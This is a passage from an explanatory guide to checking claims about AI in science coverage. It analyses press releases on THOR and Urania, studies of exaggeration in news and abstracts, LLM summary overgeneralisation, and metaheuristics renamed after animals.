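The phrase started in the paper's abstract, which ends with the claim that the method reproduces the simulation results "within seconds of computation time". Several pages later, Truong and colleagues report that the tin diagram took about 5 core hours and that molecular dynamics took 2,560. A core hour is one processor core working for an hour, so 5 core hours is 18,000 seconds on one core, or a minute if 300 cores share the work. The paper contains no other timing comparison.

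"Seconds" most likely refers to a single point on the diagram. The molecular dynamics runs covered 41 pressures at temperatures from 100 to 600 kelvin. If the tensor method covered the same range in steps of 25 kelvin, it calculated 861 points for each of two crystal forms, or 1,722 in total. Spread over 18,000 seconds, that is about ten seconds per point. In that case, the abstract's claim is accurate for a single point but not for the whole diagram.

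The figure of 400 is better supported. Dividing 2,560 by 5 gives 512, and since the 5 is rounded, "more than 400 times faster" is reasonable. But Los Alamos National Laboratory also applies the figure to copper and argon, for which the paper gives no timings.

The laboratory's two speed claims also don't fit together, which a reader could have spotted from the release alone. A calculation that takes 2,560 hours would still take 6.4 hours if it ran 400 times faster. To finish in ten seconds, it would have to run more than 900,000 times faster. The "thousands of hours" probably refers to the total for the tin diagram, and the "seconds" to one point on it.

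### The limits that disappeared

The paper's title includes "crystalline solids", and its abstract includes "identical particle crystals". The method depends on both restrictions because it needs one sharp peak and a symmetry that makes the lists repeat. A liquid has no single dominant arrangement, and an alloy contains more than one kind of atom. Truong and colleagues write that they are optimistic about extending the method, which means they haven't extended it yet.

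The release mentions crystal symmetries and names the three materials, but only a reader who knows the physics could work out that everything else is excluded. The headlines mention no limits. A commenter on the SciTechDaily story, PhysicsPundit, pointed out that this was not a general-purpose tool.

The statement that the method "replaces century-old simulations" is a quotation from Truong, the paper's lead author. The theory behind the integral is more than a century old, but simulations of this kind began in the 1940s and 1950s, when electronic computers could run them. The tin calculation still used molecular dynamics to prepare its starting structures.

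Verbs are also worth checking, because they can credit a program with work that people did. According to the release, a custom variant of the method "identifies the important crystal symmetries", but in the paper the researchers work out what the symmetry implies and build the answer into the formula.

### When the label has a defence

A word can be accurate even if the paper doesn't use it. *Calculating Feynman diagrams with matrix product states* (2026), a physics text that uses the same family of algorithms, describes tensor cross interpolation as a "learning" algorithm akin to machine learning. The program chooses a tiny fraction of the values to request and fills in the rest. The text also lists strong differences from neural networks, including the absence of gradient descent.

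A press officer at Los Alamos could have cited this in good faith. But it fits the general algorithm better than the version in the paper, because Truong and colleagues fixed the sampling points in advance, which left little for the program to choose.

Sometimes the researchers use the label themselves. Caltech's *New AI technique unravels quantum atomic vibrations in materials* is about another tensor method that speeds up heat-flow calculations 1,000 to 10,000 times. Bernardi, one of the scientists, calls it "a machine learning technique" and names it as CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, a decomposition that dates from 1970. Comparing the documents would still give the reader the method's name, which can be used to search for prior work, even though the label didn't originate with a press officer.

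### Where exaggeration usually enters

One case can't show how often overstatement starts in the press release. The best counts come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, a claim of cause and effect where the study found only a correlation, and a conclusion about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

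Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under almost the same title, with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Years | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
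| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In both samples, news stories usually exaggerated cause and effect, or the relevance of animal results to humans, when the press release had already done so, and seldom otherwise. For advice, the link appeared in the first sample but not in the replication. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a journalist adds that people shouldn't eat too much of it, the coding scheme counts that as exaggeration.

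Neither study can show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a paper's wording might lead press officers and reporters to the same overstatement independently. But Sumner and colleagues point to other evidence that releases are the main source of science news, and in the THOR case the copying is visible sentence by sentence.

They also argue that most of the responsibility lies with scientists, because universities usually draft releases with the researchers and don't publish them without the researchers' approval. This fits the THOR case, where the lead author supplied one of the strongest claims. Because both studies use the paper as the baseline, an overstatement in the abstract counts as accurate reporting when a journalist repeats it, so they would have missed "within seconds".

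There seems to be no comparable count of press releases about AI research, and the health figures shouldn't be used as a substitute. None of their three categories covers calling a method AI or calling it new. But readers can check AI claims in the same order, starting with the abstract, then the press release, then the news story.

Vicsek and colleagues (2026) and a separate study from Manchester and Groningen report that leading newspapers are more cautious about AI than critics tend to suppose. The THOR case is compatible with this. Its coverage came from sites that republish or rework press releases, so it shows little about how a science reporter at a national newspaper would have handled the story.

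### How boldly AI researchers write

The closest thing to a count for AI concerns the abstracts of papers. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) studied 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A bold abstract may simply describe a strong result, so Qiu, Chen and Li had a language model write 30 new abstracts for each paper from its methods and results alone, each in the style of a different character, from a sleep-deprived PhD student to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A model then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked which of the two made stronger claims.

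The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking chess players and sports teams, turned these contests into scores. An abstract of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so an abstract twice as strong as another should win two times in three. All the versions describe the same results, so the score reflects the writing rather than the findings.

Scores rose sharply after 2023. Papers with bolder abstracts later got more citations and media attention, even after Qiu and colleagues accounted for the peer reviewers' ratings. According to MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype*, a University of Michigan account of the project, bold writing did not predict those ratings. It seems to sway reporters but not expert readers, or at least reporters cover boldly written papers more.

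Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors using language models to write. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores showed more signs of machine-written text. But authors who like bold claims may also have adopted the tools sooner, so the size of the tools' effect is less certain than the rise itself. A high score means that the same results could have supported a more modest abstract, not that the abstract is false.

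The project suggests how to use a chatbot for this check. Qiu first asked a model to rate how much each abstract overclaimed, from 1 to 10, and it gave nearly everything a 2 or a 3. Comparing two texts about the same result worked much better, and the three-column table uses the same method.

### Why the incentives point one way

Machine-learning researchers have complained about hype for years. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes how the press and investors reward certain ways of writing. Human-like descriptions of algorithms appeal to journalists, and investors sometimes fund a start-up based on a single paper, especially after media coverage. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a loop in which hype often begins with researchers and developers, spreads through the media, funders and regulators,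 and then puts pressure on what researchers do next. Both papers argue from experience and examples, and neither measures how strong that pressure is.

Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The interviews explored difficulties including hype and the pressure to publish, and showed that making videos and posting on social media had become part of how these researchers communicate. A researcher who promotes a paper online may reach reporters without a press release, so the table needs a fourth column for online promotion. The study doesn't estimate how common exaggeration is.

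The obvious reward for a press office that exaggerates is news coverage, but exaggeration may add little or none. In Sumner's sample, 57% of releases with an exaggerated causal claim got into the news, compared with 50% of the others, and the gap was also seven points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of the differences was statistically significant, either in that sample or in the replication. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked up. They also cite an experiment in which trainee journalists were no keener on a release when it made a stronger causal claim or left out a caveat.

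Issuing a release at all seems to matter far more. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* (Alex, Ji and Flad, 2025) checked whether any of 15 US news outlets had covered each of 1,155 archaeology papers. Papers with a release on EurekAlert, a service where universities, journals and companies post releases for journalists, got coverage 71% of the time, compared with 22% for papers without one there.

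EurekAlert announced this under the headline *Science newswire EurekAlert! quadruples academic papers’ media coverage potential* (2025), which makes a good second exercise for the five steps:

- The number changed its meaning. Seventy-one per cent is about three times 22%. The "four" comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the journal and other factors, and it is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by about four would raise a 22% chance of coverage to roughly 55%, which is two and a half times as likely.
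- A word turned a correlation into a cause. "Quadruples" means that the service produces the coverage. Press officers may instead choose papers that reporters would have wanted anyway.
- A limit went missing. "Academic papers" in the headline were archaeology papers in seven journals.
- The main finding moved. Alex and colleagues were studying whether US media neglect archaeology from some parts of the world, and they included the releases as one of several factors to adjust for.

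EurekAlert's text does give the raw percentages and mentions archaeology in its first lines, so the material for correcting the headline is all there.

### When a chatbot writes the summary

Many people now read a language model's summary of a paper, which adds another step where the limits on a claim can be lost. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counts three kinds of broadening. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It might also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

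ChatGPT-4o is typical of the models that did badly. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with between 65 and 80 of the model's summaries, depending on the instructions. The figure was highest when the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, an instruction that also made broad conclusions more likely across the models in the main comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee single out ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, which overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

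In a separate comparison, the models' summaries of full medical articles were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly than summaries by human experts. That phrase comes from the paper's own abstract, but it has the same flaw as EurekAlert's "four times" because the figure is also a ratio of odds.

Some of the broader statements that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is broader than "the drug lowered blood pressure in this trial", but after several good trials it may also be true. They didn't judge whether the broader statements were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages don't cover the chatbots of late 2026.

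The pattern is still worth looking for, because people make the same changes. Truong and colleagues' method reproduced simulation results for three materials, and SciTechDaily wrote that an AI framework "now computes once-impossible physics equations". SciTechDaily's sentence uses the present tense and leaves out the materials and how many there were.

A chatbot is more useful here for searching a paper than for summarising it. If a reader asks it to copy, word for word, every sentence that mentions speed, it should find the 5 core hours as well as the "seconds". The reader can then check each quotation with an ordinary text search, and search for "artificial intelligence" to see whether the paper uses the term.

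## Identifying which method produced the result

Searching a paper for "artificial intelligence" shows who introduced the label, but not which method it refers to. In the THOR case, the term came from a laboratory's press release. The physicists behind Urania, a program that designed gravitational-wave detectors, used it in their own abstract, and the core of the method they go on to describe dates from 1970. The second check therefore means taking five questions to the methods section:

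1. What did the system learn from data? Look for a training set, and for a model that came out of it.
2. What did people write by hand? This includes equations, rules, limits and the list of permitted parts.
3. What did the program search? It may have searched designs, formulas, a network's weights or nothing.
4. What score did it optimise, and who chose that score?
5. What would be lost if the learned part were removed?

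"Training set" and "learned weights" usually indicate machine learning. "Loss function" and "gradient descent" are weaker evidence, because any optimiser may use them. If the paper leaves a question open, readers can ask the authors. The most useful question is what would have happened without the AI method, because a good answer has to include a comparison, such as that the work would have taken ten times as long, the result would have been worse, or nothing would have changed.

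### What Urania searched

A gravitational wave slightly stretches and squeezes space as it passes. LIGO, the US observatory that first detected one in 2015, uses interferometers to measure this distortion. Each sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and recombines it to reveal tiny differences between the arms' lengths. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better ways to arrange an interferometer's lasers, mirrors and other parts.

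The team estimates that ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. A gradient can't guide the choice between two layouts, because there is nothing halfway between having a mirror and not having one. They got around this with a template called the quasi-universal interferometer, a square grid of cells. Each cell has four mirrors around a beamsplitter or a Faraday isolator, which routes light differently depending on its direction. Light enters from three sides of the grid, and a detector is on the fourth. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as laser powers, distances, and the mirrors' masses and transparency. A 5×5 grid has 463.

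A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so raising a mirror's transparency gradually removes it from the layout. The program can therefore choose a layout by adjusting continuous numbers. With the right settings, the template reproduces LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. The template also contains a vast number of layouts that nobody has examined, but the program can't find any layout outside it.

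The score came from Finesse, an existing simulator that physicists wrote for this kind of instrument. In simplified form, the program minimised

*L*(*x*) = average of log *S*(*f*) + penalties

where *x* is the list of settings and *S*(*f*) is the weakest wave the detector could pick up at frequency *f*. The penalties grow when too much laser power passes through an optical element or reaches the detector.

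Krenn and colleagues averaged each design's score across 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program often found designs with narrow resonances at the tested frequencies, which scored well but would have been of little use at the frequencies in between. The program selected designs only by their score, so the physicists had to notice when the score was misleading.

### How the search worked

Urania starts with a pool of thousands of designs. Some pools are entirely random, and others include solutions from searches aimed at other frequencies. The program then runs 1,000 local optimisations in parallel, and each goes through the same cycle.

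**Choosing a starting point.** The program picks a design from the pool at random, but favours better ones according to a Boltzmann distribution. In its standard form, the probability of picking design *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(−*L*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(−*L*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole pool. This is the same exponential weighting as in the configurational integral that THOR calculated. If three designs have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and *T* is 1, the program picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A lower *T* would concentrate the choice on the best design, and a higher one would even out the odds. Weaker designs stay in play because one of them may lead to something better than the current leader.

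In **adding noise**, the program changes the chosen settings by small random amounts. An optimiser stuck in a shallow local minimum can then restart from a slightly different point and may escape.

**Going downhill.** The local optimiser is an adapted version of BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, who each published a paper on it in 1970. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope, so it tends to zigzag down a long, narrow valley. Newton's method also uses the curvature, meaning how the slope along each setting changes when any setting changes. For 187 settings, that is a table of 187 × 187 numbers, which would be expensive to calculate with a slow simulator. BFGS estimates the inverse of this table, *H*, from slopes that it has to calculate anyway. Each step is

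*x*(new) = *x* − α*Hg*

where *g* is the gradient of the loss and α is the length of the step. The program then records how far it moved, *s* = *x*(new) − *x*, and how much the gradient changed, *y* = *g*(new) − *g*. It updates the estimate with

*H*(new) = (*I* − ρ*sy*ᵀ) *H* (*I* − ρ*ys*ᵀ) + ρ*ss*ᵀ, with ρ = 1/(*y*ᵀ*s*)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula guarantees that *H*(new)*y* = *s*, so the new estimate agrees with the change in slope that the program just measured.

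With a single setting, the update reduces to *H* = *s*/*y*. Suppose the loss is 3*x*², which has a slope of 6*x*. Moving from *x* = 2 to *x* = 1 changes the slope from 12 to 6, so *s* = −1, *y* = −6 and *H* = 1/6. With α = 1, the next step goes to 1 − (1/6 × 6) = 0, the bottom of the valley. The loss for a real detector has a far less regular valley, so the program has to repeat the step many times. Urania's adapted version also keeps every setting within physical limits, such as a maximum path of four kilometres.

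If the new design is better than the one it started from, it replaces that design in the pool. Meanwhile, other processes remove parts from designs at random and add a simplified design to the pool if it is no less sensitive.

The whole search took about 1.5 million processor hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor. It produced 50 designs that beat Voyager, although the preprint's breakdown by target adds up to 59. The team then simplified some designs by hand. These simplified designs had far too much thermal noise, so the team raised the minimum path length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised them again.

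### Whether a neural network was involved

Urania has no neural network. Krenn and colleagues mention neural networks as an inspiration for the template and as a possible way for a future project to imitate the slow simulator. BFGS arguably "learns" *H* during a run, but *H* only describes the slopes around one design. The run produces a better detector, not a model that can make predictions about other designs. On the first question, then, Urania learned nothing from data, so there is no learned part to remove.

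A research group's website can be less reliable than its papers. *Generative Optical Design*, a page by the team's own group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, correctly calls Urania "gradient-based". But it also says that the program calculates exact gradients. In the preprint, a simulator that could supply exact gradients is only an idea for the future.

In that future project, removing the learned part would make each optimisation step much slower. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to predict the output of the simulator Finesse. Finesse can't supply gradients, so an optimiser has to change each setting slightly in turn and rerun the simulation. With 169 settings and about 1.2 seconds per run, one step takes more than three minutes. The network supplies gradients directly and can advance 20,000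 designs by one step in less than 0.3 seconds.

The researchers trained the network on a million random designs. Then, in each of five rounds, they used it to search for better designs, checked those with Finesse, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They compared this system, called SPROUT, with direct optimisation in Finesse. Lower sensitivity values are better.

| Adjustable settings | Time to reach 10⁻²⁰ without the network | Time with it | Best sensitivity without the network | Best with it |
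|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 2.25 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻²³ |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.56 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 1.68 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Without the network, the largest search would take about nine times as long to reach the threshold. On the smallest problem, direct optimisation found a better design than SPROUT, but it ran for five days and SPROUT ran for nine hours. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because SPROUT used graphics processors, which Finesse can't run on.

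The headline "AI designs gravitational-wave detector" could describe SPROUT, which uses machine learning, or Urania, which uses conventional optimisation. Only Urania beat Voyager. SPROUT worked with a restricted set of parts and fixed layouts, and Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues say it needs more parts and layouts to reach state-of-the-art detectors. SPROUT used Adam, a standard optimiser, both to train its network and to adjust its detectors, so a reader who saw only Adam's name in the methods section could not tell which task it was used for.

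### From "optimization algorithm" to "the AI"

In their abstract, Krenn and colleagues say they applied "artificial intelligence (AI)" to the space of possible detectors. In the body of the preprint, they call Urania a "hybrid local-global optimization algorithm". *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* has a different version of the abstract on its page at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That version uses "an intelligent computational strategy" instead of AI, but also calls the algorithm "super-human".

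The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's press release, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, calls Urania an "AI-based algorithm". It explains that the scientists turned the task into a continuous optimisation problem, but says they solved it with "methods inspired by modern machine learning", which many readers will take to mean machine learning. Urania used BFGS, an optimisation method older than modern machine learning. Kuthunur's (2025) Space.com article, *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, called Urania an "AI-powered algorithm" and did not mention optimisation.

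The most disputed wording is in Quanta Magazine's July 2025 article *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. One of the AI's designs had an extra three-kilometre ring for light to circulate in. According to the article, Rana Adhikari's team concluded that the AI was "probably using some esoteric theoretical principles" that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier.

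Urania had no access to any text, including the old Russian papers a reader might imagine it had read. The relevant physics was in the simulator's equations, which describe how light pushes on mirrors and the quantum noise this causes. A design that happened to cancel some of that noise got a better score, so the search kept it. The physicists recognised the principle later, when they analysed the design.

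The preprint suggests that this principle was "variational readout", a known proposal for reducing quantum noise. Krenn and colleagues compare it to their all-purpose design, which has a three-kilometre filter cavity, and cite a paper on it co-written by the Moscow physicist Sergey Vyatchanin. They note that, unlike the earlier proposal, the new design sends some of the light back into the interferometer. It is still interesting, and more accurate, to report that a blind search arrived at a variation on an idea that theorists had published but nobody had built.

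### Why the gain is both tenfold and 10%

The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light expects the designs to improve "the range of detectable signals by more than an order of magnitude". Quanta Magazine reports a gain of 10 to 15%, but that figure measures something different.

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same event from twice as far away. The volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so it covers eight times the volume and should detect about eight times as many events if they are evenly spread.

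| Figure | What it measures | What it applies to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | Average sensitivity | Signals after two neutron stars merge, compared with a Voyager tuned for them | Krenn and colleagues |
| 68.7 times | Expected number of events | The same design | Krenn and colleagues |
| About 50 times | Observable volume | Signals after two neutron stars merge | Caltech Experimental Gravity |
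| 2 to 5 times | Observable volume | Merging black holes, with an all-purpose detector | Caltech Experimental Gravity |
| 10 to 15% | Sensitivity | LIGO, if the ideas had been available when it was built | Adhikari, in Quanta Magazine |

Cubing 4.1 gives about 69, so the "order of magnitude" in the press release makes sense as a volume or a number of events, but not as a distance. Adhikari's percentage is a spoken estimate about the existing LIGO and isn't in the preprint. It corresponds to between 33% and 52% more volume. That is less than the doubling or more listed for the all-purpose designs, but those designs are compared with a different detector.

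The largest figures also apply to only one kind of signal, which nobody has yet observed. Kuthunur didn't mention this when reporting that the designs could expand the observable volume of the universe by a factor of 50. The physicists simplified that design enough to explain it, but the simplified version is only half as sensitive as the original. By the same cube rule, its gain in events would be about 9 times instead of 69.

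All these numbers come from simulations. Nobody has built a detector from one of Urania's designs, so the "they work" in Quanta's headline can't yet refer to those designs.

### Four examples under one label

The Quanta article gives three other examples of AI in physics, and none of them works quite like Urania.

*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) describes the most similar method, PyTheus. It represents an optical experiment as a graph, in which the points typically stand for photon paths and the lines for sources of photon pairs. PyTheus starts with every permitted line and adjusts the lines' strengths by gradient descent until the experiment produces the desired quantum state. It then removes lines one at a time, readjusting the rest, until it can't remove another without losing that state. The researchers state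 that PyTheus "does not rely on learned simulators or strategies".

One of its designs is for entanglement swapping, which links the quantum states of two particles that have never interacted. For this design, the researchers specified the final state and forbade any line between the two particles. The result was so unlike the standard 1993 design that Mario Krenn, who leads the group, was sure it was wrong. A team in China built the experiment and confirmed in December 2024 that it worked.

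The dark-matter formula did involve machine learning. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 215,854 simulated clumps of dark matter to predict the density around each clump from its neighbours. They then used an evolutionary search program called eureqa to search for short formulas that reproduced what parts of the network did. The final formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists designed by hand.

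The search for that formula would have been very hard without the network, even though the formula doesn't include it. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a relationship made of two unknown functions. If there are a billion candidates for each, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network lets the program fit each function separately, which leaves about two billion candidates. The formula was also more accurate than the network on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left the densest fifth of the clumps out of the training data, the network's error on those clumps was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089.

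The fourth example is the rediscovery of Lorentz symmetry, which is central to Einstein's theory of relativity. This symmetry means that the laws of physics are the same for observers who are rotated or moving steadily relative to one another. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (2023), from Rose Yu's group, presents LieGAN, a system that proposes ways of transforming particle data. A neural network is trained to distinguish the transformed data from the originals. If it can't, the transformation is probably a symmetry.

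Yu told Quanta that the model found the symmetry "without knowing any physics", but people still made some of the choices. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), which compares LieGAN with a newer method, points out that users have to specify the number of dimensions of the symmetry.

| Example | Learned from data | Written by hand | Searched | Score | If the learned part were removed |
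|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | Nothing | Detector template, simulator, limits | Up to several hundred detector settings | Sensitivity, with penalties for excess power | Nothing to remove |
| PyTheus | Nothing | Graph rules, target state, forbidden lines | Strengths of the lines, and which to keep | Closeness to the target state | Nothing to remove |
| Dark-matter formula | A neural network's weights | Network structure, permitted mathematical operations | Weights, then formulas | Accuracy, then accuracy and simplicity | The formula search would become far larger |
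| Lorentz symmetry | The transformations and a neural network's weights | Type of transformation, number of dimensions | Transformations and weights | Whether the network can detect the change | No result |

Two of the four use optimisation without machine learning, one combines a neural network with an evolutionary search, and one uses machine learning throughout. None uses a language model. The article mentions language models only near the end, as something that might one day help form hypotheses.

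### Which part of the complaint survives

In one online discussion, some readers objected strongly to the Quanta article, arguing that it was misleading to call Urania AI because it was an optimiser searching a space that people had defined, with a simulator that people had written. A few others misunderstood the work. One wondered whether the discovery had been in the training data, but there was no training data.

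The critics' best argument is that optimisation is everywhere in engineering, so if every use of it is AI, the term means almost nothing. Physicists have also described similar work simply as optimisation. In *Particle swarm optimization of the sensitivity of a cryogenic gravitational wave detector*, Michimura, Komori and colleagues (2018) used a population of candidate settings that move around in search of the best score. In simulation, retuning seven settings of KAGRA, a detector in Japan, increased the distance at which it could detect merging neutron stars by 10%. Urania's task was harder because it also had to find the layout, but that doesn't make it a different kind of activity.

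Calling the method AI is defensible, because search has been part of the field since the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. One sceptic in the discussion offered to bet $100 that the software's developers didn't call it AI, but they did. The designs are also valuable whatever the method is called. Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target before comparing it with their own designs, so the gains can't come only from better settings for the old layout. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics expert, told Quanta that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years, and that anything new from the software is something they had missed.

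The claim that Urania "isn't AI" is therefore wrong, or at least depends on a definition that the field has never adopted. The designs also aren't old just because BFGS is. The remaining problem is that Quanta explains PyTheus's method quite well but never explains Urania's, and the sentence about Russian physicists could lead readers to think that the program knows theory.

Saying that an AI program "used" a principle could confuse readers in 2025, because they knew that some AI systems could read papers and apply ideas from them. The word is often ordinary shorthand, and it misleads nobody when it describes an arch, because readers know what an arch is. One sentence would have prevented the confusion: "The program, a numerical optimiser, adjusted hundreds of settings in a simulated detector, and the physicists later recognised a decades-old idea in the result."

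### Other ways of dividing the work

Other headlines about AI and LIGO do refer to machine learning. Physics World's *LIGO could observe intermediate-mass black holes using artificial intelligence* (2025) covers deep loop shaping, a system that makes real-time corrections to a detector's mirrors. Its controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The detector's layout stays the same.

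Sometimes a project uses machine learning, but not for the task in the headline. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it had solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional solver, computed which faces to turn. Neural networks trained in simulation controlled the fingers and estimated the cube's position. The achievement was handling the cube, because the hand couldn't have turned it without the networks, whereas any other solver could have replaced Kociemba's algorithm. A reader of "AI solves Rubik's cube" would probably have thought the achievement was solving the puzzle.

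News reports have described rocket engines from LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, as designed by AI. The company's software, Noyron, consists largely of physical formulas, design rules and manufacturing limits that engineers have written as code. It calculates the shape of an engine from a specification, such as the thrust and the propellants, and the company test-fired one of these engines in 2024. LEAP 71 calls Noyron a "large computational engineering model", which sounds like "large language model", but Noyron's engineering knowledge doesn't come from training on text.

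## Testing whether a method is new and better than older ones

Once readers know which method produced a result, they can check two claims that often come with it: that the method is new, and that it works better than what people used before. Either claim can be true without the other. A new method can be slower than the one it is meant to replace, and a method from the 1970s can outperform last year's. The third check therefore has two parts:

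1. Is this an old method under a new name?
2. Does it beat a well-tuned older method at equal accuracy and cost?

The second part is usually harder, because the researchers who announce a method also choose what to compare it with.

### Old methods under new names

Some of the best-documented renaming is in optimisation. Many general-purpose search strategies, called metaheuristics, take their names from nature, and some of them introduced new ideas. Simulated annealing, modelled on the slow cooling of metal, sometimes accepts a worse solution so that the search can escape a dead end, and does so less often as the "temperature" falls. Evolutionary algorithms and ant colony optimisation were also new when they appeared.

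Later metaphors added much less, as Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo argue in *Beyond metaphors*, a 2026 comment in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They put the number of metaphor-based algorithms at more than 500, with inspirations that include whales, bats, musicians and zombies. Dorigo helped invent ant colony optimisation, so he doesn't object to all metaphors. They complain that the typical paper describes some striking behaviour, uses it to rename familiar steps, and then shows the resulting algorithm beating outdated or badly tuned rivals on easy problems.

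The 500 include classic algorithms as well as doubtful ones. One of the catalogues behind the figure, the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, lists both, as Oskay explains in *When Optimization Meets Clickbait*.

The grey wolf optimizer shows how to remove a metaphor. Its vocabulary describes a pack led by alpha, beta and delta wolves. In plain terms, each wolf is a candidate solution, such as a list of antenna lengths and angles, and the leaders are the three best candidates so far. For each setting, the program calculates

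*x*(new) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/3 − (*A*₁*D*₁ + *A*₂*D*₂ + *A*₃*D*₃)/3

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the leaders' values. Each *A* is a random number between −*a* and *a*, and *a* shrinks from 2 to 0 during the run. Each *D* is the distance between the candidate's present value *x* and a randomly scaled copy of a leader's value, |*Cx*₁ − *x*| for the first leader, with *C* between 0 and 2.

Each *A* is as likely to be negative as positive, so the second half of the formula averages to zero. If the leaders' values are 4, 5 and 9, the candidate's next value will be 6 on average, whatever it was before. The program picks random points around the average of the three best solutions and gradually narrows the spread.

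Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this "remarkably similar" to particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 that physicists have used to retune the KAGRA gravitational-wave detector. Its standard rule is

*v*(new) = *wv* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*), and then *x*(new) = *x* + *v*(new)

Here *v* is the candidate's velocity, *p* is the best value it has found, and *g* is the best value any candidate has found. The *r*s are random numbers between 0 and 1, and *w* and the *c*s are fixed weights. Both rules pull candidates towards an average of good solutions and add random variation. But particles keep a velocity and a memory of their own best value, and wolves don't, so "a minor variation" is a fairer description than "a copy".

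Writing the method in plain symbols also makes a flaw easier to spot. Because *D* depends on a scaled copy of the leader's value, the random scatter is smaller when the leaders' values are close to zero. The program therefore settles fastest on problems whose best answer is zero. Many standard test problems have exactly that answer, so a good score on them is little evidence that the program can design a good antenna.

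The evidence is stronger for harmony search, which takes its vocabulary from improvising jazz musicians. Oskay describes a 2010 analysis in which Dennis Weyland showed that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, a family of methods that researchers developed decades earlier. It therefore can't outperform the best evolution strategy, but other papers had reported successes with it, partly because they used weak comparisons. Renaming can also happen in good faith. The researchers behind biogeography-based optimization later showed that their method was a generalised version of a known genetic algorithm.

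Readers who can't follow the formulas can ask the researchers which existing algorithm is closest to theirs, and which line of the update rule is different. If the researchers describe the animals that inspired the method, such as wolves, instead of naming these, an optimisation specialist should look at the paper.

*Beyond metaphors* is an opinion piece, and its authors work on the automatic design tools they recommend as an alternative, but anyone can check its algebra. The paper also reports that language models have designed optimisation algorithms that outperform leading ones, so a headline about a new algorithm designed by AI may well be right.

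### Weak baselines

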